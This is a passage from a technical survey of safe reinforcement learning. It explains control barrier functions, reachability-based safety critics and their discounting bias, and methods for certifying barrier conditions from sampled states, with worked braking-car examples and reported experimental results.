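The screening works like a switching filter. The system draws several random actions and takes one that every model predicts will keep it in the certified set. If it finds none, it uses the certified policy's action. The models' predictions can differ widely in unfamiliar states, so at first the barrier certifies only a small region. As the system collects more data, the predictions differ less and the region can grow. A further loss term penalises any drop in $h$ from the previous round, to discourage the certified region from shrinking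 during training.

The form of the network guarantees the simpler requirements:

$$h(x) = 1 - \mathrm{softplus}\big(N(x) - N(x_0)\big) - B(x),$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state, $N$ is the network and $B$ is a hand-written function that is near 0 on ordinary states and above 1 on failures. At the start $h$ is about $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$, and on failures it is negative, whatever the weights. Training has to deal only with the requirement on next states, and it does so by searching for the certified states that violate it worst.

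Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, three of which reward the system for moving close to the safety limit. CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. Four existing methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on the two-variable pendulum, although two of them had also received extra data that included failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than CRABS on both cart-pole tasks. A version of CRABS with a fixed hand-written barrier had many violations, so CRABS needed the learned barrier to avoid them.

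Zero violations in these tests does not guarantee safety, because Luo and Ma treat the spread between the models' predictions as the range of possible next states, and the true next state may fall outside it. They also used only systems with two to four state variables, because in higher dimensions they had difficulty learning a sufficiently accurate dynamics model, even near the recorded data.

Later methods have mostly relaxed the demand for zero violations. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter a policy's actions during training and also reward it for safe behaviour, so that the policy learns the constraint and can run without a filter after training. They tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows failures and learns from them, training its barrier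 on separate stores of safe and unsafe states sorted by a safety sensor. It bounds the probability of leaving the certified set, but this bounds the probability of failure only if the learned set contains no unsafe states.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also settle for a probability, since in a system with random disturbances there may be no policy that is certain to stay safe. In the sign convention used here, their barrier is at most 1 everywhere, at or below zero on failures and at least $1-\eta$ at the start, and its expected fall per step is at most $c$. The probability of failure within $T$ steps is then at most

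$$\eta + cT.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0002$, the bound is 5% over 200 steps. Over 5,000 steps it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The barrier is a weighted sum of bumps centred on recorded states, so its weights can be found with a linear program. The system learns the barrier together with the policy and replaces actions that would break the barrier's conditions. Because the true dynamics are unknown, the system has to estimate the barrier's expected fall from data, and the estimate approaches the true value only as the data grow. The estimate is least reliable early in training, when the system has learned the least about what is dangerous.

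## Turning a reachability safety critic into a barrier

Many reinforcement-learning systems already include a *safety critic*, a network that predicts future violations from a state or a state-action pair. Engineers could use this critic as a barrier instead of training a separate one, but whether this works depends on what the critic predicts. The best candidate estimates the *reachability value*, which is the lowest safety margin the system will ever reach if it takes the safest actions from now on.

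### The value and its equation

Let $F(x,u)$ be the state one step after action $u$ in state $x$, and let $\ell$ be the margin function. The reachability value is

$$V(x) = \max_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(x_t), \qquad x_0=x,$$

which is the policy value of the best possible policy. It satisfies a fixed-point equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in this form:

$$V(x)=\min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(F(x,u))\big\}.$$

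The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the lowest margin from the next state on. For an approaching car, $V$ is the familiar $d - s^2/2$, apart from small effects of the step length.

Both barrier conditions follow from this equation, much as they did for policy values. $V$ never exceeds $\ell$ or the best next value, so it is negative on every failure and some action gives

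$$V(F(x,u)) \ge V(x) \ge (1-\eta)\,V(x)$$

wherever $V(x)\ge 0$, for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. And $V(x)\ge 0$ means that some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, so the certified set is the maximal safe set. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, give the continuous-time version, which holds wherever $V$ has a gradient.

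The argument uses only the equation, so it covers every solution, including those that differ from the true value. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for critics that take a state and an action. Any solution that certifies at least one state is a valid barrier, and the true value is the largest solution. The constants that emptied the certified sets in *VertexCBF* are also solutions, but they certify no states.

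*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the wrong solutions more closely for critics that output only "safe" or "doomed". Except for the solution that marks everything as doomed, each one marks as safe a set that the system can stay in forever but cannot enter from outside. The half-braking set $d \ge s^2$ is therefore not a solution, because a car at $d=3$, $s=2$ is outside it and can enter it by braking fully. A wrong solution can leave out a whole separate region, such as one of two rooms with no door between them, but it cannot leave out just the edge of a region if the system can get from that edge back into the rest.

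### What different critics measure

*Risk critics* predict the expected sum of future failures, with later failures discounted. If an episode ends at the first failure and that failure comes after $k$ steps, the sum is $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. (Barrier papers also use $\gamma$ for the gain, which is written $\kappa$ from here on.) An exact risk critic for the safest policy is zero throughout the maximal safe set. Its slope there is also zero, so it gives a filter no direction for correcting an action.

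A related critic predicts the total future cost of violations, which the system must keep below a limit. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, object that any positive limit permits some violations, and that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior experience with the task.

| Learned function | What its threshold means | Slope inside the safe set | Training data |
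|---|---|---|---|
| Risk critic | A tolerable chance or total of failures, which the engineer chooses | Zero if the critic is exact | Transitions, each marked as a failure or not |
| Reachability critic | At zero, the edge of the maximal safe set | Shows which changes of state raise the lowest future margin | Transitions, with a margin for each state |
| Barrier | At zero, the edge of a set in which the system can stay, possibly a smaller one | Shaped by the decrease term during training | Safe and unsafe states, with a dynamics model or recorded next states |

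A reachability critic needs more informative data than a risk critic, because a crash sensor alone doesn't measure how far the system is from a crash. But its zero level has a fixed meaning, so nobody has to tune a threshold. Ganai and colleagues list learned reachability critics for systems with up to 112 state variables, most of them laser-scanner readings.

The reachability critic loses its advantage when the outcome of an action is random. Suppose an action leads to a state of value 1 with probability 0.9 and a state of value $-1$ with probability 0.1. The average is 0.8, which looks safe despite the one-in-ten chance of failure. For random systems, Ganai and colleagues instead recommend a critic that estimates the probability of ever reaching a failure.

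### Why learning needs a discount

*Temporal-difference learning*, the standard way to train critics, repeatedly moves the estimate at each state towards the right-hand side of the equation, calculated with the current estimates. This can fail at the start for the reachability value, because any constant below every margin already solves the equation. For example, if all margins are above $-5$, a network that outputs $-5$ everywhere, or $-7$ everywhere, never changes.

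Learning would be reliable if each update brought any two estimates closer together. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates reach it from any start. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, obtained a contraction by discounting. To derive their equation, imagine that after every step the episode continues with probability $\gamma$ and ends with probability $1-\gamma$. If it ends now, the lowest margin is the present one. If it continues, the lowest margin is the smaller of the present margin and the next value. Weighting the two cases gives

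$$V_\gamma(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\,\min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V_\gamma(F(x,u))\big\}.$$

Taking a minimum with $\ell$ or a maximum over actions never increases the difference between two estimates, and the factor $\gamma$ then shrinks it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the two networks above start 2 apart and are at most 0.013 apart after 500 full updates. Fisac and colleagues could therefore use ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. They trained critics for a lunar lander and for a running robot with 18 state variables, according to the survey by Ganai and colleagues.

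### Crashes that look safe

The discount makes the critic optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 at every state before a crash and $-1$ from the crash onwards, and the crash is unavoidable. The true value is $-1$ however far away the crash is. The discounted value is $-1$ at the crash, $(1-\gamma) - \gamma = 1-2\gamma$ one step earlier, and in general

$$V_\gamma = 1 - 2\gamma^k$$

for a crash $k$ steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this turns positive at $k=69$, so the critic classifies a doomed state as safe if the crash is 69 or more steps away. For a robot that updates 50 times a second, that is just under 1.4 seconds. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 moves the limit to 693 steps, but it also makes the contraction ten times slower.

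The limit also depends on the scale of the margins. With a margin of 9 before the crash and $-1$ after it, a state only 11 steps from the crash looks safe at $\gamma=0.99$. Capping the margin at a small positive number can reduce the error, but the critic then has little slope far from danger.

Expanding the equation shows how the error arises in general:

$$V_\gamma(x) = \max_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \Big\{\ell(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^j\big(\ell(x_j)-\ell(x_{j-1})\big)\Big\}.$$

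The discounted value is the present margin plus every future change in the margin, weighted less the later it comes. This is the discrete-time form of So and colleagues' discounted value, with $\gamma = e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$.

For the car, the formula shortens the stopping distance. At $d=3$, $s=3$, the car needs 4.5 units to stop, so it can't avoid the wall. But with 50 steps per time unit and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted stopping distance is about 2.87, so the critic has a value of $+0.13$ at this state. This happens even if the simulator lets the car pass through the wall and stop 1.5 units behind it.

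The discounted value's slope is also wrong. At this speed, the true value falls by 3 per unit of additional speed, while the discounted value falls by about 1.5. Under full braking, the discounted value therefore falls at a rate of about 1.5, but a gain of 1 permits a rate of only 0.13, so the quadratic program has no solution at a state that the critic certifies.

Fisac and colleagues' equation also shows by how much the decrease condition can fail. At a state where $V_\gamma=0$, the best next value can be as low as $-\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\ell(x)$, which is about $-0.03$ for a car 3 units from the wall with $\gamma=0.99$. This shortfall disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the usual remedy, as with So and colleagues' discount, is to raise $\gamma$ gradually towards 1 during training, for example from 0.9. Since training has to stop at some $\gamma$ below 1, states that lead to a crash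 far enough ahead still look safe.

### New equations from 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to remove this bias. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margins themselves instead of averaging them. They work out the problem of reaching a target and state that avoiding failure is analogous. Leaving aside the margins between steps, their equation for avoiding failure is

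$$V(x) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\ \gamma\max_u V(F(x,u))\big\}.$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so a doomed state always has a negative value. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that, for any $\gamma$ below 1, the update is a contraction and its fixed point has the correct sign everywhere. They confirm the theory using a known model of a double integrator, which has the same dynamics as the braking car.

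But the weights $\gamma^t$ shrink to zero, so the lowest discounted margin over an infinite future is exactly zero at every state in the maximal safe set. This flat function still meets the discrete barrier conditions, but a filter can use it only to check whether the next state is safe. In the earlier example, a crash 500 steps away has a value of $-0.0066$, which a network with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish from zero.

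Ganai and colleagues credit an equation of the same form to Akametalu and colleagues, and note that it matches Fisac and colleagues' equation if the margin only indicates whether there is a failure. With a margin of 0 outside failure and $-1$ inside, both equations give $-\gamma^k$ for doomed states and 0 for safe ones. So the optimism in Fisac and colleagues' equation comes from the positive margins before a crash, which also give the critic a useful slope.

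*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts a reward for reaching safety. A policy earns 1 when it first reaches a base set that the engineer already knows to be safe, and nothing if it fails before then. Arriving after $k$ steps discounts this reward to $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. For the car, the base set could be all states in which it is at rest in front of the wall. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, the discounted value is positive at the same states as the undiscounted one.

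A network with finite accuracy needs a threshold slightly above zero. This threshold is conservative because it excludes safe states that are far from arrival. However, the value measures time to arrival, not clearance. A car parked a centimetre from the wall has the highest possible value, and the value jumps to zero at the edge of the maximal safe set. A filter that followed the value's slope would stop the car quickly, regardless of where it stops.

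*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how far each update looks ahead. It draws a random number of steps $n$, with a mean of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and records the lowest margin over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, the training target is the smaller of this margin and the critic's estimate at the end of those steps. Otherwise, the target is the margin alone. The update is a contraction whenever $\delta<1$, and its fixed point approaches the true value as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

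For any $\lambda$ below 1, their proof also shows that the fixed point is never lower than the true value, so the remaining error is still optimistic. In the example with margins of 1 and $-1$, their settings of $\lambda=\delta=0.99$ give

$$1 - 2\,(0.99)^k(1 + 0.01k),$$

which turns positive at $k=167$. This improves on 69 steps, but a doomed state can still look safe.

The measured improvement was much larger. Chen and colleagues trained critics for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Their critic classified 0.2% of doomed states as safe when the robot walked on flat ground, 6.5% when it walked on rough ground, and 6.1% when balls were thrown at it, compared with 49%, 60% and 60% for Fisac and colleagues' equation. On the real robot, the rates were 20% for pushes and 31% for balls, compared with 45% and 72%.

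Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to slow learning, because a one-step update carries information about a failure back by only one step. As support, they report that their own method with $\lambda=0$, which they describe as undiscounted, does about as badly as the baseline. But with $\lambda=0$ and $\delta=0.99$, their equation is identical to Fisac and colleagues' with $\gamma=0.99$, so the comparison cannot separate slow learning from the discounting bias. All these critics also evaluate a fixed walking policy, so they predict whether that policy will fail, not whether a better one could recover.

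A bounded horizon also avoids the problem. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) learns the value backwards from a final time, where it equals the margin. No constant satisfies that final condition unless the margin is constant, so the method needs neither a contraction nor a discount. The result covers only the chosen horizon, so a short one can certify states as safe even when later failure is unavoidable, as *VertexCBF*'s short plans did.

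Fisac and colleagues' equation is still used. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with the task reward, so that more reward stops raising a policy's value once its safety value is lower than its reward value. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the discounted value from recorded driving data. Both methods recover the exact safe set only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

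### Building the gain into the value

Choi and colleagues weight margins in the opposite direction, so that later ones count for more. Their *control barrier-value function* for a horizon that ends at time $T$ is

$$B(x,t) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]}\ e^{\kappa(\tau-t)}\,\ell(x(\tau)).$$

The full definition also includes a worst-case disturbance, such as wind, within known bounds. With $\kappa=0$ the function is the ordinary reachability value. The weights are positive for every $\kappa$, so the set where $B\ge0$ is always the set of states from which the system can stay safe until $T$.

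In steps of length $\Delta t$, the function satisfies

$$B(x,t) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\ e^{\kappa\Delta t}\max_u B(F(x,u),\,t+\Delta t)\big\}.$$

The best next value is therefore at least $e^{-\kappa\Delta t}B(x,t)$, which is the discrete decrease condition with $1-\eta = e^{-\kappa\Delta t}$. The same factor explains why temporal-difference learning does not suit this function. Since $e^{\kappa\Delta t}$ exceeds 1, an update can enlarge errors instead of shrinking them. Choi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by computing backwards from time $T$, where $B=\ell$. They do this on a grid by solving

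$$0=\min\Big\{\ell - B,\ \ \frac{\partial B}{\partial t} + \max_u \nabla B\cdot\big(f+g\,u\big) + \kappa B\Big\},$$

here without the disturbance. The grid limits them to a few state variables, and $B$ can have kinks, where the filter has no gradient to use.

Choi and colleagues wanted a filter that was less strict than one that never lets $V$ fall, and less jerky than a switching filter. The braking car shows that the second aim can fail. With a gain of 1 and a horizon long enough for the car to stop, the smallest weighted margin at $d=3$, $s=2$ is the present one, so $B=3$. Around this state $B$ equals the distance, whose rate of change does not depend on the action, and the filter permits full acceleration.

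At a distance of 3, this changes when the speed exceeds about 2.29. The smallest weighted margin then lies in the future, and only the best action satisfies the decrease condition, so the filter requires full braking. A switching filter would impose full braking just as abruptly at a speed of 2.45. The ordinary value $d-s^2/2$ with a gain of 1 is gentler on this system because it already requires half-strength braking at a speed of 2.

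### Training a network on the equation

Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, replace the grid with a network of the form

$$B_\theta(x,t,\kappa) = \ell(x) + (T-t)\,N_\theta(x,t,\kappa).$$

At $t=T$ the second term vanishes, so the network meets the final condition whatever its weights. This rules out the constant solutions that make networks trained on the time-independent equation fail. The loss is the average size of the right-hand side of Choi and colleagues' equation at random states, times and gains. Training therefore requires the dynamics and the input limits, but no labels or recorded runs. The network's sine units smooth the kinks in the exact function.

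The gain is one of the inputs, so an engineer can change it after training. The neural barrier that Kim and colleagues used for comparison must be retrained for each gain.

For a Dubins car with three state variables, the network could be compared with a grid solution. At gains from 0 to 1, the learned and true safe sets overlapped by 97% to 98%. The network wrongly included about 2% of the points and wrongly excluded less than 1%. Training took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

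In the larger test, three such cars, with nine state variables in total, had to avoid one another. Each method trained for about seven hours. With the quadratic-program filter, the ordinary neural barrier wrongly certified the starting state in 28% to 31% of runs. The reachability network did so in 0.8% of runs at a gain of 0, 1.4% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 1. A statistical correction, covered in the next section, reduced the reachability network's rate to zero but made the filter reject more safe states.

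No certified start led to a collision when the cars had no task controller and followed only the network's safest actions. The remaining errors therefore appeared when the filter let the cars pursue their goals close to the boundary, where the filter relies on the network's slope as well as its sign. This is good evidence that training on the equation handles input limits better than the ordinary loss does, but it comes from one baseline and one nine-variable problem.

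### A barrier from an ordinary reward

A margin function is not always available. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, show that the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning can be enough. The system earns a reward of 1 for every step that does not end in failure, and the episode stops at the first failure. The best achievable sum of discounted rewards is then

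$$V^*(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if the system can stay safe forever,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} & \text{if it must fail within } k \text{ steps,}\\[1ex] 0 & \text{in failure.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that every doomed state leads to failure within at most $H$ steps. Then all doomed states have values of at most $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, and all safe states have the higher value $1/(1-\gamma)$. For any threshold $R$ above the first number and no higher than the second, Tan and colleagues prove that

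$$h(x) = V^*(x) - R$$

is a control barrier function. It is negative on failures because $V^*$ is zero there. At a safe state some action leads to another safe state, where $h$ has the same value, so the decrease condition holds too.

The theorem extends to a learned value with a limited error. The gap between safe and doomed states is $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, so a threshold can still separate them if the error is everywhere less than half the gap:

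$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma^H}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, values range from 0 to 100, and for $H=10$ the allowance is 45.2. The paper's text gives about 47, which does not match its theorem. Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, which is true for $H=10$, but the allowance shrinks quickly as $H$ grows. A car with a top speed of 3 can take almost 3 time units to hit a wall that it cannot avoid. At 50 steps per time unit, that is about 150 steps, which leaves an allowance of 11. For $H=500$, the allowance is 0.33. The error must also stay within the bound at the worst state, whereas training reduces the average error.

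With margins of 1 and $-1$, Fisac and colleagues' discounted reachability value equals $2(1-\gamma)V^*-1$. A threshold of zero on that value corresponds to $R = 1/(2(1-\gamma))$, or 50 at $\gamma=0.99$. Tan and colleagues used this threshold in their cart-pole experiments. It wrongly labels a state safe if its unavoidable crash is 69 or more steps away, so it is reliable only if every unavoidable crash happens sooner.

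A higher threshold fixes this only when the margin takes two values. With real distances, the discounted value depends on both the time until the crash and the size of the margins before it, so a single threshold no longer separates safe states from doomed ones. Castellano and colleagues object to thresholds more generally. The system may be unable to stay in a set that is only approximately right, so even a cautious threshold on an approximate critic does not guarantee lasting safety. Their method trains a classifier on the undiscounted equation for whether a state is safe or doomed, and adds states already known to be safe to keep the classifier from marking every state as doomed.

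Tan and colleagues' barrier is flat inside the safe set because all safe states have the same value. A trained network will have some slope there, but it comes from approximation error and is useless for correcting an action. The function therefore suits a filter that tests candidate actions one at a time by checking whether the next state's value is above the threshold.

### Filtering without a dynamics model

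Testing an action this way normally requires a model to predict the next state. A critic that takes both the state and the action makes the model unnecessary. Its exact value is

$$Q(x,u)=\min\big\{\ell(x),\ V(F(x,u))\big\},$$

the lowest margin if the system takes action $u$ now and the safest actions afterwards. The filter picks the action closest to the nominal one for which $Q(x,u)\ge 0$. He and colleagues call such a function a *state-action control barrier function*. It must come with a set of non-failure states in which at least one action has $Q\ge0$ at every state, and every such action must lead back into the set.

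The network learns $Q$ from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state $x'$. In the sign convention used here, He and colleagues minimise

$$\sum\Big(\min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u'}Q(x',u')\big\} - Q(x,u)\Big)^2 \;-\; \rho\sum Q(x,u).$$

The first sum enforces the fixed-point equation. The second pushes $Q$ upwards, because the equation has many solutions and the true value is the largest of them.

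This upward push can also make the critic overestimate safety. If each update treats the target as fixed, as temporal-difference learning does, the best fit lies $\rho/2$ above the target. The excess accumulates from step to step, so with $\rho=0.01$ and a margin of $-1$ at the crash, a state about 200 steps earlier looks safe even though the crash is already unavoidable. He and colleagues found that training with this loss was numerically stable with and without a discount, but they do not claim a guarantee for either version. To get a guarantee, they use another method, which learns from a known safe controller and tightens the constraints to allow for a bounded learning error.

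The condition $Q\ge0$ restricts nothing until the last moment, like a switching filter. Using the critic in the discrete decrease condition gives a more gradual filter:

$$Q(x,u)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\max_{u'}Q(x,u').$$

If the highest $Q$ is at least zero, the action that attains it always satisfies this condition, so the filter always has an allowed action at a certified state. At $d=3$, $s=2$, with steps of 0.1 and $\eta=0.1$, the condition requires braking at about half strength, as the quadratic program does with a gain of 1. The plain condition $Q\ge0$ would still let the car accelerate fully.

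Rao and colleagues call filters that use a safety critic as a barrier "Q-CBF" filters and cite Oh and colleagues (2025) among those who built them. They point out that these filters still have to solve for a corrected action at every update. $Q$ is generally not linear in the action, so the problem is no longer a quadratic program. For a car with one control, the filter can try a hundred actions, but an equally fine grid for a robot with six actuators would contain a trillion actions.

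He and colleagues argue that removing the model also removes a source of error, since errors in a learned model and a learned barrier compound. But the critic now has to learn the effect of every action from data, and the maximum in its training target favours actions whose values it overestimates. If the recorded transitions contain no hard braking at high speed, the $Q$ values for that action are guesses, and the filter has no dynamics model to check them against.

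## Checking the conditions on sampled states

All the training methods so far test the barrier conditions at a finite number of states. A loss of zero shows that the conditions hold at those states, but a moving car spends nearly all its time at states in between, where they may fail. One remedy is to limit how fast the barrier can change between samples. This can prove the conditions for a whole region, but it needs a great many samples. Another is to treat the samples as a random survey, which needs far fewer of them but only puts an upper bound on how common violations are and doesn't show where they occur.

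### From samples to a whole region

The theorem Robey and colleagues proved in 2020 requires a *covering sample*, a finite set of states such that every state in a region lies within $\epsilon$ of one of them. Their expert states meet this requirement automatically, because the region consists of balls of radius $\epsilon$ around those states.

Suppose that at every sample $x_i$ some allowed action $u_i$ satisfies the decrease condition with a margin $m_d$. Hold that action fixed, and let

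$$q_i(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u_i\big) + \kappa h(x)$$

measure how well it does at a nearby state $x$. At the sample itself, $q_i$ is at least $m_d$. Let $L_q$ be a *Lipschitz constant* of $q_i$, which means that $q_i$ changes by at most $L_q$ per unit of distance. Every state $x$ in the region has a sample within $\epsilon$, so

$$q_i(x) \;\ge\; q_i(x_i) - L_q\lVert x-x_i\rVert \;\ge\; m_d - L_q\,\epsilon.$$

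If $\epsilon \le m_d/L_q$, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the action $u_i$ also satisfies the decrease condition at $x$. This is sufficient because the definition of a barrier requires only that some allowed action satisfy the condition.

The same argument establishes the sign of $h$, using a Lipschitz constant $L_h$ for $h$ itself. If $h \le -m_f$ at every failure sample and every point in the failure layer is less than $m_f/L_h$ from one of these samples, then $h$ is negative throughout the layer.

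In the braking-car example, the cautious barrier that illustrated Liu and colleagues' method, $h = d - 0.1\,s - s^2/2$, satisfies the decrease condition with a slack of at least 0.1 throughout its certified set, given full braking and a gain of 1. At speeds up to 3, $q_i$ changes by at most 3.26 per unit of distance between states. Every certified state must therefore lie within $0.1/3.26 \approx 0.031$ of a sample, which takes a grid of about 5,500 points for $d$ up to 5.

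The exact barrier $d - s^2/2$ has no slack at its edge, so no finite sample can prove it this way, however dense.

### The number of samples

As with grid methods, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering a region of width $r$ in $n$ variables takes on the order of $(r/\epsilon)^n$ samples. At 60 points per dimension, two variables need 3,600 samples, six need about $4.7\times10^{10}$, and the F-16 model's sixteen need about $2.8\times10^{28}$. A computer that checked a billion states a second would finish the six-variable grid in 47 seconds and the sixteen-variable grid in about 900 billion years.

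Even these counts are too low. The centre of a grid cell lies further from its corners as the number of dimensions grows, so the grid must be finer to keep $\epsilon$ the same. Matching the two-variable grid's $\epsilon$ takes 27 times the earlier count for six variables, and 17 million times the earlier count for sixteen.

Robey and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations concentrate on the part of the state space that matters for the task, which makes $r$ smaller. With six variables, halving $r$ divides the count by 64. This helps when the number of variables is moderate, but the count still grows exponentially with that number.

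### How steep is the network?

The theorem also needs a value for $L_q$, and this is the harder problem for a neural network. By the product rule,

$$L_q \le L_{\nabla h}\,M_F + M_{\nabla h}\,L_F + \kappa L_h,$$

where $M_F$ and $L_F$ are the highest speed and the Lipschitz constant of the motion under the fixed action, and $M_{\nabla h}$ and $L_{\nabla h}$ are the same two quantities for the gradient of $h$. The bound therefore depends on how fast the network's *slope* changes. For a ReLU network the slope jumps, so $L_{\nabla h}$ is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

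Computing even $L_h$ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. For the usual activation functions, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a quick upper bound, but Robey and colleagues warn that it is quite loose. Each norm is the most that a layer can stretch any direction, and the layers rarely all stretch the same direction the most. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together stretch every direction by exactly 10. For a system with six variables, a bound that is ten times too high makes the covering sample a million times larger.

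Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives much tighter bounds on $L_h$. For the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, Robey and colleagues had to rely on sampling after training. The largest sampled value is a lower bound on the true constant, but the proof needs an upper bound. If there is a steep patch between the samples, both tests miss it: the test of the condition and the test of whether the samples are dense enough.

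The gap affects their planar experiment too. With a spacing of 0.0167 and a margin of 0.01, $q_i$ must not change by more than 0.6 per unit of distance. To check this, they computed the slope at each sample and used it as the bound for the surrounding ball, although the slope may be higher elsewhere in the ball. The next section covers later solvers that bound a network's derivatives over whole regions.

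### Fewer samples away from the edge

The cautious car barrier has a slack of 0.1 at the edge of its certified set but 0.9 at $d=3$, $s=2$, so a sample at that state can certify a circle nine times as wide as one at the edge. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* bases a method for discrete-time systems on this observation. The discrete-time condition contains no gradient of $h$, so the method needs only the constant $L_h$ and a constant $L_F$ that bounds how far apart one controlled step can move two neighbouring states.

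Suppose every sample passes a strict test, $h(x') \ge (1-\eta)h(x) + m$, where $x'$ is the next state. The aim is to prove a weaker condition for all states, with a faster permitted decay $\bar\eta \ge \eta$. Where $h$ is at least $c$, each sample beats the weaker condition by at least $m + (\bar\eta-\eta)c$, so the permitted distance is

$$\epsilon = \frac{m + (\bar\eta-\eta)\,c}{L_h\,(L_F + 1 - \bar\eta)}.$$

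The method divides the certified set into layers by the value of $h$ and samples each layer only as densely as this formula requires. The paper's example is a nonlinear system with two state variables and limited inputs. With $\bar\eta=0.4$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.003 at the edge of the set and 0.032 where $h$ is 0.5, so the inner layer needs about 120 times fewer samples per unit of area than the edge.

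| Decay $\bar\eta$ to prove | Samples at one density | Samples in layers | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 |

The layered checks took between 6 and 15 seconds on a laptop. A failed check yields a state that the engineer can add to the training data. But the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the proof still depends on an estimate of $L_F$, which is hard to bound because the controller solves an optimization at every step. The paper uses the largest spread among sampled pairs of states. As with slopes, this estimate can be below the true value but not above it.

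### What random samples show

Random testing needs no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a share $p$ of all states violates a condition, and an engineer draws $N$ independent states. The chance that every one of them passes is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

If $p$ were larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, a clean result would have a probability below $\delta$. So after $N$ samples without a violation, the engineer can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

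$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For a million samples and $\delta = 0.001$, the violating share is at most $6.9\times10^{-6}$, or about seven states in a million. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so a million samples give the same bound for the car and the jet. The samples must be new. If an engineer retrains the network on the states that failed and then tests it on the same sample, finding no violations proves little.

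The bound is weaker than it looks because $p$ is a share of states under the engineer's sampling distribution, which is usually uniform over the whole region, and a filtered system does not visit states uniformly. When the nominal policy keeps driving the system towards unsafe states, the filter holds it near the boundary of the certified set, where a violation does the most harm. If the boundary region holds 1% of the samples, all the violations the bound permits could lie inside it, in which case up to 0.07% of that region could violate the conditions. A robot that updates 50 times a second and visits states in this region at random could then encounter a violation every 29 seconds on average. A nominal policy that steers towards the violating states would reach them sooner.

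An engineer can remove much of this weakness by sampling the boundary region itself, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested their quadcopter barrier. A million samples with no violations limit the share of the region that violates the conditions to seven in a million.

When there are many variables, a small share of the volume can also span a wide region. The largest ball that fits inside a 16-dimensional cube touches every face but fills only 3.6 millionths of the cube's volume. If the conditions failed throughout that ball, a million random samples would all miss it about 3% of the time.

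*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* combines the statistical and covering arguments, but the same geometry limits this approach. If the states without enough slack make up a small enough volume, they cannot contain a large ball, so each of them lies close to a state that has slack. The covering argument then proves the condition everywhere, with a known confidence. This works well in two dimensions, but halving the radius of the largest possible ball takes about four times as many samples with two variables and about 65,000 times as many with sixteen.

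### Guarantees for whole runs

An engineer may care less about the share of faulty states than about the chance that the next run ends in a failure. The *scenario approach* can answer that question. It comes from optimization under uncertainty, where a solution should satisfy infinitely many constraints but the solver sees only $N$ random ones. For a convex problem with $k$ unknowns, the probability that the solution violates more than a share $p$ of all constraints is at most

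$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

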